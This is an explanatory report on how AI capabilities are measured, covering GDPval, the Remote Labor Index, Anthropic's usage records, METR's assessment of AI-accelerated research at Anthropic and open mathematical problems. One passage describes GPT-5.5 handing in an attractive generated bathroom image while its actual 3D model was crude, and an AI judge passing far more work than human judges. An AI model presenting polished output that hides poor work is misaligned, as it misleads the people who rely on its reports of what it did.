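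In GDPval, expert judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. When the benchmark came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties) and the standard GPT-5.2 had reached 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). Counting ties therefore reduces the Pro version's lead from 10 points to 3.

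Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares different models' work. This version can rank new models, but it can't show how often they match a professional, because it doesn't use professionals' work.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real commissions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI collected 240 finished freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, video and music. The Decoder reports that 358 verified freelancers supplied them. The projects took an average of 29 hours and cost the original clients about $600 each. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

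| System | Results from | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the top score in July as 16.1%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter in practice. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be. These results all predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

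Part of the rise comes from better working conditions. In the first tests, the models had one hour per project and little relevant software. In July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its price per piece of text is higher. More time and software alone can't explain the rise, since Opus 4.5 had more of both than the first models and still scored only about 4%.

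The makers also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. They adjusted it until its pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human judges' rate of about 3%. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as the human judges did. It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so its results were usable as a ranking but greatly overstated how much work the newer models could do. For one commission, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using 3D software.

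### Why the two levels were so different

In February 2026, the best systems matched professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval and 4% of those in the Remote Labor Index. The grading method doesn't obviously explain the gap, because for both benchmarks people compare the AI's work with a professional's.

The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. This is evidence against a more natural explanation, which Brand and Burnham mention, that the difference is due to the length of the projects. Results on a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, also weaken that explanation. Its tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take about 2 hours, much less than GDPval's, yet the best score in February was only 30%. Its designers had made the tasks hard for AI models and surrounded them with irrelevant files.

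The type of work probably matters most. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and the results are usually office documents. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that judges can assess by looking or listening, so it has far more animation, 3D design and audio, where models are weaker. Less capable software also held the models back, because Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that the testers used.

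The two benchmarks also differ in how realistic their tasks are. Experts wrote the GDPval tasks for the benchmark and supplied the files needed for them, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses jobs that clients had paid for. In both, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, with no client to answer questions or ask for changes.

Neither percentage measures how much of an occupation AI can take over, because the 30 tasks for each GDPval occupation aren't a random sample of that occupation's work, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out most kinds of remote work. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on both rise, but mainly by letting people delegate separate tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking.

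General scores predict these results to some extent. Zhu found that GDPval and other economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor, so a general index should predict them fairly well. That analysis did not include the Remote Labor Index, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough check. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and completed 1.7% of the projects, Opus 4.6 has 155 and completed 4.2%, and Fable 5 has 162.5 and completed 15.8%. The ECI's formula fits all three with a slope of about 0.19. Two other models fit less well. The same curve predicts 1.7% for Opus 4.5, which completed about 4%, and 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 1.25%. The ECI therefore predicted the broad rise but not the order of models with similar ECI scores. For GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 166, the curve predicts about 27%.

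### Records of everyday use

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes Anthropic's analysis of two million records of people and businesses using Claude in November 2025. When companies' software sent tasks directly to Claude, Claude succeeded on about 60% of those that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. Anthropic estimated that the success rate fell to 50% for tasks of 3.5 hours. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, it fell to 50% for tasks of about 19 hours.

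Anthropic attributes the difference to back-and-forth conversation. A user who reads a draft can correct a mistake before the rest of the work depends on it. Tests that allow only one set of instructions may therefore understate what a person and a model can do together.

These success rates have two weaknesses. First, Claude judged its own success from the transcripts, and an AI judge's pass rate can be far from human judges', as it was on the Remote Labor Index. Second, users tend to bring tasks they expect a model to handle. If they bring long tasks only when these look suitable, success will seem to fall more slowly with task length than it would on randomly chosen tasks.

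Even so, the records led Anthropic to lower its forecast. It had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity. Allowing for failures reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and also allowing for essential parts of jobs that AI can't speed up reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Records of output are harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that researchers became more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.

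### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, based on benchmark scores, records of this kind and about 15 interviews. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

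METR's assessment measures progress mainly with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so it can't confirm that benchmark scores predict real work. It does offer evidence on whether AI is useful in one demanding kind of work, AI research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in progress. According to Infobae, METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped researchers and had not yet replaced them.

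The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff also said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers very little weight. People answered quickly, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The 2025 trial is another reason for caution, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

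METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader tasks that are hard to specify. For example, it is harder for a programmer to know when they have finished deciding what a product needs than when they have made existing code run twice as fast. Anthropic's index may overstate general progress for this reason, but METR also notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

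Some evidence also points to fast progress on vaguer tasks. On Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. These are still programming tasks, though, and models did badly in METR's November tests of judgment.

### Open mathematical problems as an outside check

Unsolved mathematical problems offer a check on ability that doesn't depend on keeping test questions secret, because no benchmark from before 2026 could have contained the answer to a problem that was still unsolved. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most striking results concerns 3-SAT, a basic logic problem. Computer scientists had widely assumed that solving it takes exponential time, meaning that the work multiplies with every few variables added. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted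 this assumption. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presents another refutation, for which an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

Famous successes could still mislead if nobody counted the failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the blogger djbinder, started from the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most, so the problems were not chosen for their suitability for AI. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI did more than search for counterexamples.

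Memorised answers cannot explain these results, and neither can careless grading where a computer has checked the proof. The results are also evidence that the sharp rise in FrontierMath scores in 2026 reflected a real gain in mathematical ability.

Test scores are much weaker evidence about abilities the tests don't measure. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in June 2026 and completed 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's projects in July. Both were the best results at the time, as one would expect if some models are better at most things. But a model can lead at two kinds of work while being excellent at one and poor at the other. A general factor describes how models differ from one another and doesn't imply that any model is equally good at everything.

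Mathematics also gives a machine advantages that building and legal work seldom offer. The question is exact, everything needed to answer it is in writing, and a system can make thousands of attempts without harming anyone.

### Why scores and usefulness can part

The cost of checking an answer explains much of this difference. Suppose a job takes h hours by hand. Giving it to an AI system takes c hours of instructing and checking, and the system succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person notices and does the job by hand. The expected time with AI is

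c + (1 − p) × h

AI saves time when its chance of success, p, is greater than c/h, where c is the time it takes to instruct the AI and check its work, and h is the time a person would take to do the job. For a 5-hour job that takes 1 hour to instruct and check, AI has to succeed more than 20% of the time. If instructing and checking take 4 hours, the threshold rises to 80%. Developers who know a project well have a small h, and careful review makes c large, which could help explain why good models slowed people down in 2025. When a computer can check a proof in minutes, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts may still be useful.

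The formula assumes that the person catches every failure. Where undetected mistakes do damage, as in medicine or payments, the required success rate is even higher. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus therefore objects to drawing strong conclusions from METR's headline time horizons, which require success only half the time. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter.

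Running the model also costs money. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8% of them. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950 (150/0.158), compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. For Opus 4.8, with a $50 limit and an 8.3% success rate, the cost would be about $600. These are upper bounds on the running cost, because many projects cost less than the limit, but they leave out the cost of having someone pick out the acceptable results.

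Most tests also usually give the model all the information it needs, while instructions at work can leave out things employees already know, such as which customer always pays late or which manager hates long reports. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) took long tasks from three benchmarks and deleted parts of the instructions, such as a goal, a limit or an input file. They ran agents on the results to find out which deletions caused failures, and released 285 tasks. The agents could ask a simulated user for help, but leading models differed widely in how well they recovered. Some asked poor questions, asked too many, or misunderstood the answers. Two models with equal scores on the complete instructions could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are at work.

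Test designers remove such difficulties partly because they need tasks that they can grade. METR rated many of its earlier software tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that these tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Progress was similar on the tidier and messier tasks, which is encouraging, but the set had no tasks as messy as writing a research paper. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences from real work that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom require conserving a limited resource, and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes.

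Scores can also understate what a system can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes agents that built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions) in early 2026. Either would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested. Both jobs had unusually clear specifications.
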